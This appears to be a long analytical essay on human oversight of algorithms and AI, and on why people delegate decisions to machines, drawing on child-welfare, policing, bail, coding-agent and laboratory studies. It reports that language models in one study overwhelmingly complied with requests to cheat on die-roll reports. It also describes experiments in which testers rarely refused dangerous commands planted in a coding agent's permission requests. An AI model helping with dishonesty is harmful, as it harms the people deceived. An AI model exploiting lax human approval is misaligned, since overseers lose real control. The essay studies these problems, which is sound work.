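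*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier studies that people typically make the wrong decision about when to depart from an algorithm. That is too strong as a general rule, given the results from Allegheny County and a later randomised trial in child protection.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 child welfare referrals in a US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly selected group of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in this group, even though the teams investigated no more families overall.

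The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they did not get this result by following the score. Their written notes suggest that having the score let them spend less time digging through a family's history and more on what had changed recently, which the tool had little data on. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including ones where the workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this comparison depends on modelling because the algorithm decided no cases alone.

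Child protection workers in both counties had their own sources of information and experience using them. A team of five is also more likely to include someone who looks at the file. Many people who now review AI output work alone, on material they did not produce and may never have read.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Software developers are the clearest example, because machine-written code has grown so fast. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. No engineer can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so people have to choose what to review.

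Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking them first. According to Anthropic, these users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. When the data was collected, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

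Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between the user's messages), and more experienced people did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, instead stressed that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

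Both readings fit the numbers, and Anthropic lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely people are watching. The default settings also steer new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may come from users discovering a different setting.

Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in smaller shares the user had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. That could be enough if the agent is nearly always right. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while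 the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Usage data cannot show how many errors people missed, so Anthropic later planted some. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

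Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier requests, only about 5% did. Fatigue could explain the decline, and 50 harmless requests in a row also teach people to expect harmless requests. People who click through quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the decline may come from a change in who was still being tested. Whatever caused the decline, the refusal rate was already very low early in the session.

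The testers had less to lose than a developer working on their own project, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check by default. Still, its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the study. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the work plans the agent presents.

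That contrast suggests that users still care what the agent does. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes, in ordinary language, something the user has an opinion about, while a permission request interrupts the work with a technical command that is almost always safe. The 39% shows that the same group of people will read and push back when they can answer the question, though it doesn't measure errors caught, since users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different.

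### What acceptance rates leave open

Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. The score affects whether she gets regular patrols, a place in a shelter or much less protection. Officers receive training in overruling the system, but they accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study, so the pattern may be old.

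Officers may accept the score because they believe it, have no time to question it, cannot think of a better estimate or fear blame for a wrong override, so acceptance alone does not show that they are using the computer to avoid responsibility. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers on how officers use the tool in their decisions. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also reports that Spain's interior ministry has rarely let academics see the data.

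Employers can also cause checking to fail. *How Context Matters*, a study of a profiling algorithm in Polish employment offices, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well caseworkers oversee the system. Earlier research had focused on the limits of individual attention. In Allegheny County, rejecting a mandatory flag was harder than accepting it because rejection required a supervisor's signature, so staff may have accepted some flags to avoid the paperwork.

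The strongest field evidence that motive matters comes from bail courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes, so that a judge who follows the algorithm's advice to release a defendant is less exposed to blame if the release goes wrong. But the court records would look the same if judges had taken the recommendation as further evidence that release was safe.

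## Why delegating a hard decision brings relief

Experiments can test for a wish to avoid blame more directly than court records can, because researchers control how hard a choice is, which people will learn who made it, and who else is available to make it. The experiments that established this motive used human delegates, such as a friend, a doctor or a colleague.

According to psychologists, people delegate hard decisions because they expect to blame themselves if they choose badly. When options are close or hard to compare, people expect a higher chance of picking the worse one. Letting someone else choose removes some of the self-blame, though the risk of a bad outcome remains.

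### What delegation removes

The explanation depends on the difference between disappointment and regret. People feel disappointment when an outcome falls short of their hopes, whoever caused it, and regret when they hold themselves responsible for it. A diner who orders the fish and dislikes it may feel both. If the waiter picked the fish, the diner may be just as disappointed but has less to regret.

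If the delegate is no better at choosing, the gain from delegating is roughly:

gain = chance of a bad outcome × (self-blame after choosing − self-blame after delegating)

Suppose people would feel 10 units of self-blame for a bad outcome if they made the choice themselves and 6 if they delegated it. Delegating then reduces expected self-blame by one unit when the chance of a bad outcome is 25% and by two units when it is 50%. A harder choice, with its higher chance of a bad outcome, therefore gives people more reason to delegate, even to someone no more likely to choose well. People also delegate because they think someone else will choose better, and experimenters have had trouble separating the two reasons.

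*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reports a pilot study and eight experiments. In the pilot, 196 people ranked 14 ice cream flavours and imagined that only their fourth and fifth choices were left. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected to feel less responsible for a flavour they disliked if they had asked the server to pick it (4.52) than if they had picked it themselves (5.91). They expected to hold the server more responsible when she picked (3.27) than when they did (1.69), but still less responsible than themselves, so they expected delegating to remove only part of their responsibility.

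### Handing over hard choices

Steffel and Williams then made choices easier or harder and counted how many people delegated them to someone else. The choices about earphones and jelly beans were real, and participants imagined the other situations.

| Decision | What made it harder | Delegated when easier | Delegated when harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Two similar pairs, not two different types | 11% | 28% |
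| Jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours, not 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery for a neck injury | Medical jargon, not plain language | 20% | 38% |
| A new doctor | Each doctor better on one important point | 29% | 44% |
| A film to rent | Fourth against fifth choice, not fourth against tenth | 44% | 66% |

The jelly bean difference could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. The pattern also has explanations other than self-blame. When a friend picks the film, someone torn between two options has less to lose than someone who much prefers one, so it makes sense to delegate the choice when torn and keep it otherwise. The surgery experiment avoids this problem because the options were the same in both versions. But a doctor understands medical jargon better than most patients do, which is a good reason to ask the doctor.

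People may also delegate to save effort. If they delegate because a choice isn't worth the trouble, they should do it less when the choice matters more. Some participants choosing a new doctor read that they would have to keep that doctor for a year, while others read that they could switch freely. The two groups delegated about equally often, but this was a weak test because the first group rated the decision only slightly more important (4.93 against 4.56 out of 7).

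In the film experiment, 68% of people delegated when the friend had seen both films, compared with 42% when the friend had seen neither. A harder choice raised delegation by a similar amount in both cases, from 57% to 79% with the informed friend and from 30% to 54% with the uninformed one. More than half of the people facing a close choice were willing to give it to someone who had seen neither film. Steffel and Williams see this as a sign that people wanted to pass on responsibility more than they wanted a better decision.

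In a further experiment, 823 people said how much they would like Jenny to choose their ice cream, then imagined choosing alone and disliking the result. They rated how much regret they would feel (for example, how much they would want to kick themselves) and how much disappointment (for example, how powerless they would feel to get a good flavour). In the statistical model, expected regret was directly linked to delegation, while expected disappointment was linked to it only through regret.

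However, the estimated effect of difficulty on delegation through regret was small, between 0.003 and 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The effect through perceived difficulty alone, without either feeling, was between 0.18 and 0.41 points. Participants also answered the questions about feelings after stating their preference, so some may have adjusted their answers to match it. Expected regret probably contributes to delegation, but these results don't show that it is the main reason.

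Delegation also differs from other ways of avoiding a choice. Someone who postpones a decision still has to face it later, and someone who opts out gets nothing. When Steffel and Williams let people refuse ice cream, a harder choice raised delegation from 32% to 42% but left refusals at about 5%. Unappealing flavours raised refusals from 1% to 9%, while delegation stayed about the same. In an imagined tea shop with 30 teas, 37% of people bought one when they had to choose alone, compared with 86% when they could ask an employee to choose.

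### Choosing for other people

People may have more to fear from a bad choice when someone else has to live with it. In experiments that Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham published in 2016, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves, according to Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders*.

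Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes two of the experiments. In one, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. They did so more often for their boss's trip than for their own, especially when the hotels had two stars rather than five. In the other, all the hotels were unappealing, and some participants read that their boss would never know who had booked. They delegated less than those whose boss would know, so fear of blame played a part, but they still delegated more than people booking for themselves. Steffel concludes that the prospect of feeling responsible is enough to make many people delegate. Participants may also have delegated more for their boss because they knew less about what their boss would like.

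The comparison with coin flips is better evidence about responsibility, because a coin can make the choice as easily as an office manager can, but nobody can blame it. Choosing for someone else made people more inclined to delegate, but it did not have the same effect on flipping a coin or delaying the decision.

People also delegated less when official responsibility would stay with them. They avoided passing choices to colleagues below them, even if official responsibility would move, because they expected to be blamed anyway. Overall, they delegated more to colleagues with expertise, but when they had only bad options, they handed the decision to any colleague who could take responsibility, including one with no relevant knowledge.

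### Lower confidence when others are affected

In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions*, Edelson, Polania and colleagues (2018) studied the same reluctance with real payoffs. Participants could choose between a risky and a safe option or leave the choice to their group. The decision affected only their own payoff in some rounds and every member's in others. Most people were less willing to decide when the group was affected, which the researchers call responsibility aversion. According to Neuroscience News' *Follow the Leader*, this aversion did not depend on how a person felt about risk, losses or being in control. People needed to be more certain of the best option before deciding for others.

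That finding suggests that people may instead delegate a decision because they doubt their own judgment, without thinking about how they will feel afterwards. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, tested this with a task that has a right answer. Participants saw two circles of dots, said which held more and rated how sure they were. Correct answers earned money either for them alone or for all four members of their group.

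Participants were equally accurate whether they played for themselves or for the group, but they were less confident when the group's money was at stake. Their confidence was still lower for the group in a version that showed them after every answer whether they had been right. The amount of money did not explain the difference. In a separate experiment where people played only for themselves, quadrupling the reward made them slower but no less confident.

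In another task, participants could hand the decision to a panel of experts that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers left delegated decisions out of the accuracy score they later announced to the group, so delegating to either panel protected a participant from embarrassment. When playing for the group, participants used the 90% panel more but not the 70% panel, which a wish for that protection alone would not explain. In the researchers' model, the drop in confidence was enough to produce this increase, with no added wish to delegate.

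This is the best evidence that people can seem to be escaping responsibility when they are really underestimating themselves. But it doesn't rule out self-blame. People had little reason to use the weaker panel on easy rounds, when they were already more than 70% sure, so there was less room for an increase. Bao and colleagues also suggest that expecting guilt or blame may lower confidence.

### Whether people feel better afterwards

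In most of these experiments, people said what they would do or how they expected to feel. Expecting less regret differs from feeling relieved once a decision is out of your hands. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) comes closer to measuring that relief.

Researchers analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. In the nine American cases the parents had made the decision, and in the ten French cases the doctors had. American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less distress. But the two groups differed in other ways. The American parents had less continuity in their baby's care, for example, and the French parents seemed to have more confidence in their doctors.

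To isolate the effect of choosing, the researchers asked 177 students to imagine being the parents of such a baby. Some decided for themselves whether to withdraw treatment, and others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it. Negative feelings (on a scale from 1 to 9) averaged 7.35 among those who chose withdrawal and 6.61 among those whose doctors chose it after explaining the alternative. The choosers felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was the best one, so doubt about the decision doesn't explain their distress. A third group, whose doctors never mentioned an alternative, felt as bad as the choosers (7.53), so having someone else decide helped only when people knew what the other option had been.

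In a later experiment, some of the doctors added that in their opinion there was "nothing else to be done" but withdraw treatment. Choosers felt worse than non-choosers without that sentence (7.42 against 6.40), but about the same with it (6.81 and 6.89). Botti and colleagues conclude that choosers feel better when they see themselves less as the cause of the death. The averages suggest that only about half of the change came from choosers feeling better, and the rest from non-choosers feeling worse.

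The doctors either asked these parents and students to decide or decided for them, so no parent or student delegated the decision. The results show that people whose doctors make a painful decision for them can feel less bad than people who make it themselves, but not that handing a decision over reduces distress.

There is even less evidence on how long any relief lasts. The students answered straight away, and the interviewers contacted the parents two to three months after the death and did not follow up later. Delphine, a French mother who felt she was coping, said of her grief, "Maybe it will come after, I do not know."

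### The wish to stay in control

People who dislike making a decision may still want to be the one who makes it. In the first student experiment by Botti and colleagues, those who had to choose rated how much they liked doing so at 1.60 out of 9, but their preference for having left the choice to the doctors averaged only 2.74. Those whose doctors had decided were more interested in having made the choice themselves, at 4.76. Some of the French parents also resented having no say.

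Steffel and Williams suggest that people miss a choice when someone takes it away, but may be glad to give it up voluntarily. Even so, most people in their experiments with real earphones and jelly beans chose for themselves, including 72% of those offered two similar pairs of earphones.

Participants in the dots experiments by Bao and colleagues preferred on average to decide for themselves, even when the experts were more likely to be right, and they earned less as a result. They delegated more when the decision affected the group, but still less than would have earned the most. A person can therefore be averse to responsibility and still delegate too little. Edelson and colleagues likewise found that responsibility aversion was unrelated to how often someone delegated overall.

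Deciding for someone else does not always feel like a burden either. Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Decisions for Others*, had 34 people make risky choices with their own money and with a stranger's. Participants were less afraid of losses with the stranger's money, perhaps because they expected less regret. Who the other person is may matter. Bao's participants lost more confidence when they felt closer to their group, and few people feel close to a stranger or expect to answer to one, as they might to a boss.

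### Whether a machine can take responsibility

A machine seems a poor delegate by the standards of the 2016 experiments. It has no official position and can't pay damages. The overseer usually remains officially responsible for its output, and people in the experiments were less willing to delegate to a colleague when they kept that responsibility. Many workers also treat software much like a junior assistant, whose mistakes are blamed on whoever assigned the work. If people see a machine as little more than an elaborate way to flip a coin, using it should bring them little relief.

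But people may feel less responsible even without formally transferring responsibility. The students whose doctors said that nothing else could be done still made the decision themselves, yet they felt no worse than the students who had not made it. A confident recommendation from a machine might work the same way, by letting an overseer feel that the facts settled the matter. The overseer could also feel that the company that built the machine, or the employer that required its use, shares the blame.

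Employees can see a delegated decision as a burden they would rather avoid, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. A manager who worries about imposing on a colleague may therefore find it easier to delegate to a machine.

If people delegate because they doubt themselves, it matters much less whether the delegate can take responsibility. Participants in the dots experiments saw little more of the experts than an accuracy figure on a screen, yet they still turned to the better panel more often when the outcome affected others. If a machine and a person are equally accurate, people who doubt themselves should use each about equally, while people who want to escape blame should prefer whichever can take more of it.

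## Passing decisions to machines to shed responsibility

By letting the people who lose from a decision impose fines, economists have measured how much blame a delegate can take.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One student, the decider, could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair split that gave nine points each to the decider and a second student and one point each to the other two. The decider could also leave the choice to the second student, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two students who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

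Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to fines. When they delegated and the second student chose it, they lost only 1.31 points, about 70% less, and the second student lost 3.96. Many deciders seem to have expected this, since 56% of 36 delegated, compared with 17% of 35 when nobody could impose fines. Those groups were small, but when other students played ten rounds with fines, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

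In another version, deciders could delegate only to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. They were fined 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split and 4.64 when they chose it themselves, so using the die cut the fine by about 36%. Delegating can therefore reduce the blame on the decider even when nobody can fine the delegate, though only by about half as much as delegating to a person can.

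When there were no fines, two thirds of deciders took the nine points openly, though they could still have felt guilty about it. Fear of a penalty seems to have been a much stronger reason to delegate than a wish to feel less responsible.

### Offering a donation choice to an AI

Like a die, an AI has no points to lose, but it can appear to weigh the options as a student would. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested how attractive this makes AI as a delegate for decisions that affect other people's lives.

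Participants read about two charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, rates among the best. By default, the researchers would give $5 in the participant's name to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy a mosquito net for one child. The participant could switch the gift to $7 for Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. The researchers paid the donation for about one participant in ten.

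Before choosing a charity, some participants could leave the choice to another participant, whose own decision the researchers would copy, and others could leave it to an AI they were told nothing about. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity got the money.

In the first study, of 800 mostly student participants, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. In the second, which used representative samples totaling more than 4,800 people from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Most people in both studies made the decision themselves, but people in both countries delegated to the AI more often than to a person, and the gap did not differ detectably by age or gender.

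People still delegated more often to the AI than to another person when they were told that delegating would not burden that person. In a further study of 592 Americans, some read in red type that the other participant had already chosen and would not have to do anything. About 11% delegated to a person with or without that message, compared with 18.6% who delegated to the AI.

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the decision is real than when it is imagined. To test this, the second study asked about half the participants only to imagine the donation.

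| Delegate on offer | Delegated when hypothetical | Delegated when real | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% | +3.8 points |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% | −4.7 points |

Hüholt and Szech had predicted that delegation to AI would rise, but not that delegation to people would fall. A wish to escape responsibility should, on its own, increase both. They suggest that people may think, "if a human decides, it should be me". That is plausible, but more than half of the AI's growing lead came from the fall in delegation to people. The rise in delegation to AI was only just statistically significant.

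The paper makes the effect sound larger by describing delegation to AI as 40% less likely when the decision was hypothetical. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.60, which measures something else. The odds of delegating are the number of people who delegated divided by the number who did not. Going from a real to a hypothetical decision changed them as follows:

AI: 0.350 / 0.423 = 0.83

another participant: 0.261 / 0.190 = 1.38 (from unrounded odds)

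ratio of the two changes: 0.83 / 1.38 = 0.60

The odds of delegating to the AI therefore fell by 17%, and the share of people who did so fell by 13%. The 0.60 measures how differently the two kinds of delegation responded to the stakes.

The real and hypothetical versions also differed in effort. People who kept a real decision had 20 seconds to choose a charity, while people who kept a hypothetical one never had to choose. Delegating a real decision therefore saved some effort, which could account for part of the 3.8-point rise. It cannot explain why delegation to people fell, because the same time limit applied when the delegate was a person.

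### Whether people talk up the AI's competence

Hüholt and Szech propose that people who want to be rid of a decision persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it, so that delegating seems sensible rather than evasive. Few people know how well an AI makes moral choices, which leaves plenty of room for this belief. Economists call such ambiguity moral wiggle room, because it lets people do what suits them and still believe they acted well.

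To test this, the researchers asked everyone in the second study to rate the AI's ability from 1 to 5, for example by saying whether they agreed that "AI can make good moral decisions". Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The groups were random, so being offered an AI in a real decision probably raised people's opinion of it. The increase was small, though, and the averages stayed below 3, the middle of the scale.

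But self-deception isn't the only possible explanation. A university that lets an AI direct real money to charity implies that the AI is fit for the job, so participants could reasonably have thought better of it. A hypothetical offer implies less, and an offer of a human delegate implies nothing about AI. The researchers also never asked how well people thought the other participant would choose, so people may overstate how well human delegates would choose in the same way.

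Participants' own explanations point mainly to competence. In the first study, people who delegated wrote down why, and some gave more than one reason. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Reason given | Delegated to a person (27 people) | Delegated to the AI (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 1 (4%) | 30 (44%) |
| The choice was hard or they had no clear preference | 14 (52%) | 22 (32%) |
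| They had too little information | 5 (19%) | 7 (10%) |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 (44%) | 13 (19%) |

About 400 participants could delegate to an AI and about 400 to a human, and almost the same number in each group did so to hand over responsibility. The percentage giving this reason is higher among those who chose the human mainly because fewer people chose the human. The AI attracted 41 more delegators than the human did, and 29 more people who expected a better decision. This suggests that belief in the AI's competence accounts for most of its lead.

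Someone who has persuaded themselves that the AI is competent would say that they chose it for its competence. Hüholt and Szech trained the AI on other participants' choices, so it had no special insight into charity. But participants did not know that, and their belief in its competence could have been honest. The choice depended partly on facts, such as how deadly each condition is and whether families use the nets, and an AI might well know more about these than a stranger would.

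In the second study, people who delegated chose their reasons from a list, and they chose avoiding responsibility more often when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people admit to this motive more readily when nothing is at stake. The simpler reading is that fewer people had the motive when the donation was real, which would count against their explanation.

They also report that people who delegated felt less responsible than people who kept the decision, and that this gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. They measured responsibility by averaging three ratings: how responsible people wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how morally obliged they felt to decide. Their regression implies nearly equal averages for people who delegated to the AI (3.13) and people who delegated to a person (3.21). Most of the difference between the gaps comes from people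 who kept the decision, who averaged 4.13 if they could have delegated to the AI and 3.97 if they could have delegated to a person. People who want little responsibility may also be more likely to delegate, so these figures do not show that delegating made anyone feel less responsible.

It therefore remains reasonable to think that people delegate because it suits them to believe the AI is competent, though the evidence is modest. A better test would tell participants how the AI had performed in the past, which would make it harder for them to imagine that a mediocre AI was a good one. If they then delegated much less, this self-serving belief would probably explain why people delegate more without that information.

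### Selfish choices and vague instructions

People have more to feel guilty about when they gain from a decision at someone else's expense. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less money.

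In a control version, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps. This let the researchers separate the effect of treating the AI as responsible from the effect of not dealing with the recipient directly. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and generous people, who would normally give more, were more likely to do so. This makes it less likely that the people who involved it were those who already planned to keep more. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people had more guilt to avoid. Some people may also have involved ChatGPT out of curiosity, which comparing it with a plain program does not control for. Even so, this is better evidence of responsibility offloading than the donation studies, because sending a payment code takes no special competence.

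Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people's honesty when they delegate to a machine depends heavily on how they instruct it. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

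When participants had to specify which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they picked one of three sets of examples to train the machine, about 50% picked the honest set. When they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare using the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

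Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The experiments still show a real change, because the vaguer methods also made full cheating more likely relative to partial cheating.

In a second experiment, participants could either report for themselves or use the machine. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when vague instructions allowed some deniability, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they had. Deniability seems to have changed what people asked for but not whether they delegated.

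People do not seem to ask machines for more dishonesty than they ask of other people. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no evidence of a difference between the two. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, although they would have earned more by obeying. The machines, which ran on language models from 2023 and 2024, overwhelmingly complied. A human delegate may refuse and so make people face what they have asked for, which these machines rarely did.

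### When a machine can take responsibility

A wish to share responsibility may also drive people away from machines. Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, asked 806 people to choose between human and algorithmic advice on medical and financial decisions. Participants considered the human advisers more responsible, which made them more likely to choose the human, even after the researchers allowed for how competent each adviser seemed.

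When the researchers made it harder to pass responsibility to an adviser, participants changed their view of how responsible the human adviser was, but not their view of the algorithm. One likely reason is that they had never expected an algorithm to take much responsibility. The decisions were imaginary, and participants rated the advisers' responsibility before choosing, which may have made them think about it more. Still, the researchers asked directly about the motive that Hüholt and Szech mostly had to infer.

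A theory that the same motive pushes people both towards machines and away from them explains little unless it specifies when each should happen. Which way people go probably depends largely on who the human alternative is. An adviser on a medical or financial decision has a role and can share the blame if things go wrong. The other participant in the donation studies was a stranger with no known expertise, who would never have to answer for the result. Hüholt and Szech consider their estimate of the AI's lead a lower bound, because they told people nothing that might have made the AI more appealing. But Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance to AI when the alternative was an expert, so an expert human delegate might have removed the lead altogether.

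It also matters who is judging. Nobody could punish participants for the donation, so they only had to satisfy their own conscience, and people can be flexible about that. Hüholt and Szech cite Dong and Bocian's finding that people hold an AI more responsible for wrongdoing they committed themselves than for wrongdoing by others.

Outsiders are less willing to let people shift responsibility to a machine. When a person and an AI share a task and something goes wrong, people put more of the responsibility on the human than they do when two humans share it, according to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026). In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers also shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, but the effect was very small.

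Handing a decision to a machine is therefore a good way to shed responsibility when a person mainly wants to feel better about the choice and nobody will ask about it. It helps if the machine's ability is uncertain enough that using it seems reasonable, and if the alternative is an equally uninformed stranger. It works poorly when a boss or a court will want to know who decided, or when a qualified colleague could share the decision. Most overseers are closer to this last situation, because their employers appoint them partly to answer for the outcome.

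### From delegating to checking

These experiments are limited evidence about overseers, because delegating a decision differs from checking one. People who delegated the donation did so before there was any output to look at, and they never learned the result. Overseers see the output and remain officially responsible for it, however little they scrutinize it. The donation study also had no wrong answer to catch, since both charities were good.

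According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most studies of how people use AI for advice and decisions examine what people intend or say they do, rather than how much they rely on AI when a decision has consequences.

If wanting to avoid responsibility weakens oversight, it most likely does so by making people overrate the machine's competence. An overseer who overrates the machine will expect fewer errors and check less, while sincerely believing that less checking is enough. To an observer, this would look like ordinary trust. But in the donation study, the whole effect on beliefs was 0.18 points on a five-point scale, so it would probably make only a small difference to how carefully people check.

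Hüholt and Szech cite evidence from Krügel and colleagues that people leave a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefits them. Self-interest is enough to explain this, though being able to blame the machine may make people more comfortable doing it.

Drivers of self-driving cars are overseers, because they have to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what influences their decision to take over. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of what was happening around them. Their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over. The researchers suggest that automation may encourage people to avoid the responsibility to intervene, but the result fits misplaced trust at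 least as well. The drivers said they accepted responsibility, and the study measured their intentions, not what they did at the wheel.

If avoiding responsibility weakens scrutiny, people who habitually avoid decisions should check an AI's answers less. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave 810 volunteers a questionnaire measuring this habit, which psychologists call buckpassing. The volunteers then judged whether ten nutrition statements were facts or myths. For each statement, they could ask to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. The researchers arranged for four of the ten verdicts to be wrong.

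People who scored high on buckpassing asked for the AI's verdict on 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. They also spent less time on the explanations and said they relied on the AI more. But the link between buckpassing and asking for a verdict was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinions of AI. In that analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in buckpassing raised the odds of asking by about 16%. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average had about 80% higher odds of asking than those who rated it above average.

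The questionnaire also mixes the desire to avoid responsibility with the desire for a better decision. Someone who doesn't mind responsibility at all could still agree with one of its statements, "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people use AI to escape responsibility.

The study is more informative about what happens once people have seen an answer. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people judged 23% of statements correctly if they had looked at it and 57% if they had not. When it was right, they judged 90% correctly after looking and 84% without. People probably looked when they were unsure, so looking did less harm than the first gap suggests. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who scored high and low on buckpassing, which suggests that the habit did little to harm their final judgments.

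*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) tested whether people check more carefully when an error would have worse consequences. Fifty-two participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease in 40 pictures of creatures made of blocks, once alone and once with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

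The high-stakes group spent longer on its diagnoses with the AI but ended up wrong more often when the AI was wrong. Taking longer helped people in the low-stakes group keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1).

Johnson mentions diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when someone else shares a decision, as one possible explanation. Another is that the pictures were hard and the pressure made people doubt their own judgment. The two groups trusted the AI equally and rated the diagnoses as equally important, so it is unclear how much more responsible the high-stakes group felt. People who only wanted to avoid the decision would also have had little reason to spend longer on it, which makes self-doubt the more likely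 explanation.

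## How blame and liability affect the choice to follow a machine

An overseer who trusts their own judgment and isn't seeking relief may still follow a machine because rejecting its output seems more likely to get them into trouble. Whether rejection is in fact riskier for them depends on how people react in four cases.

| | Overseer follows | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | No error, so nobody has much reason to look back | Harm, after the overseer dismissed a correct output |
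| **Machine is wrong** | Harm, but the overseer and the machine made the same mistake | No error, and often nobody learns that the overseer prevented one |

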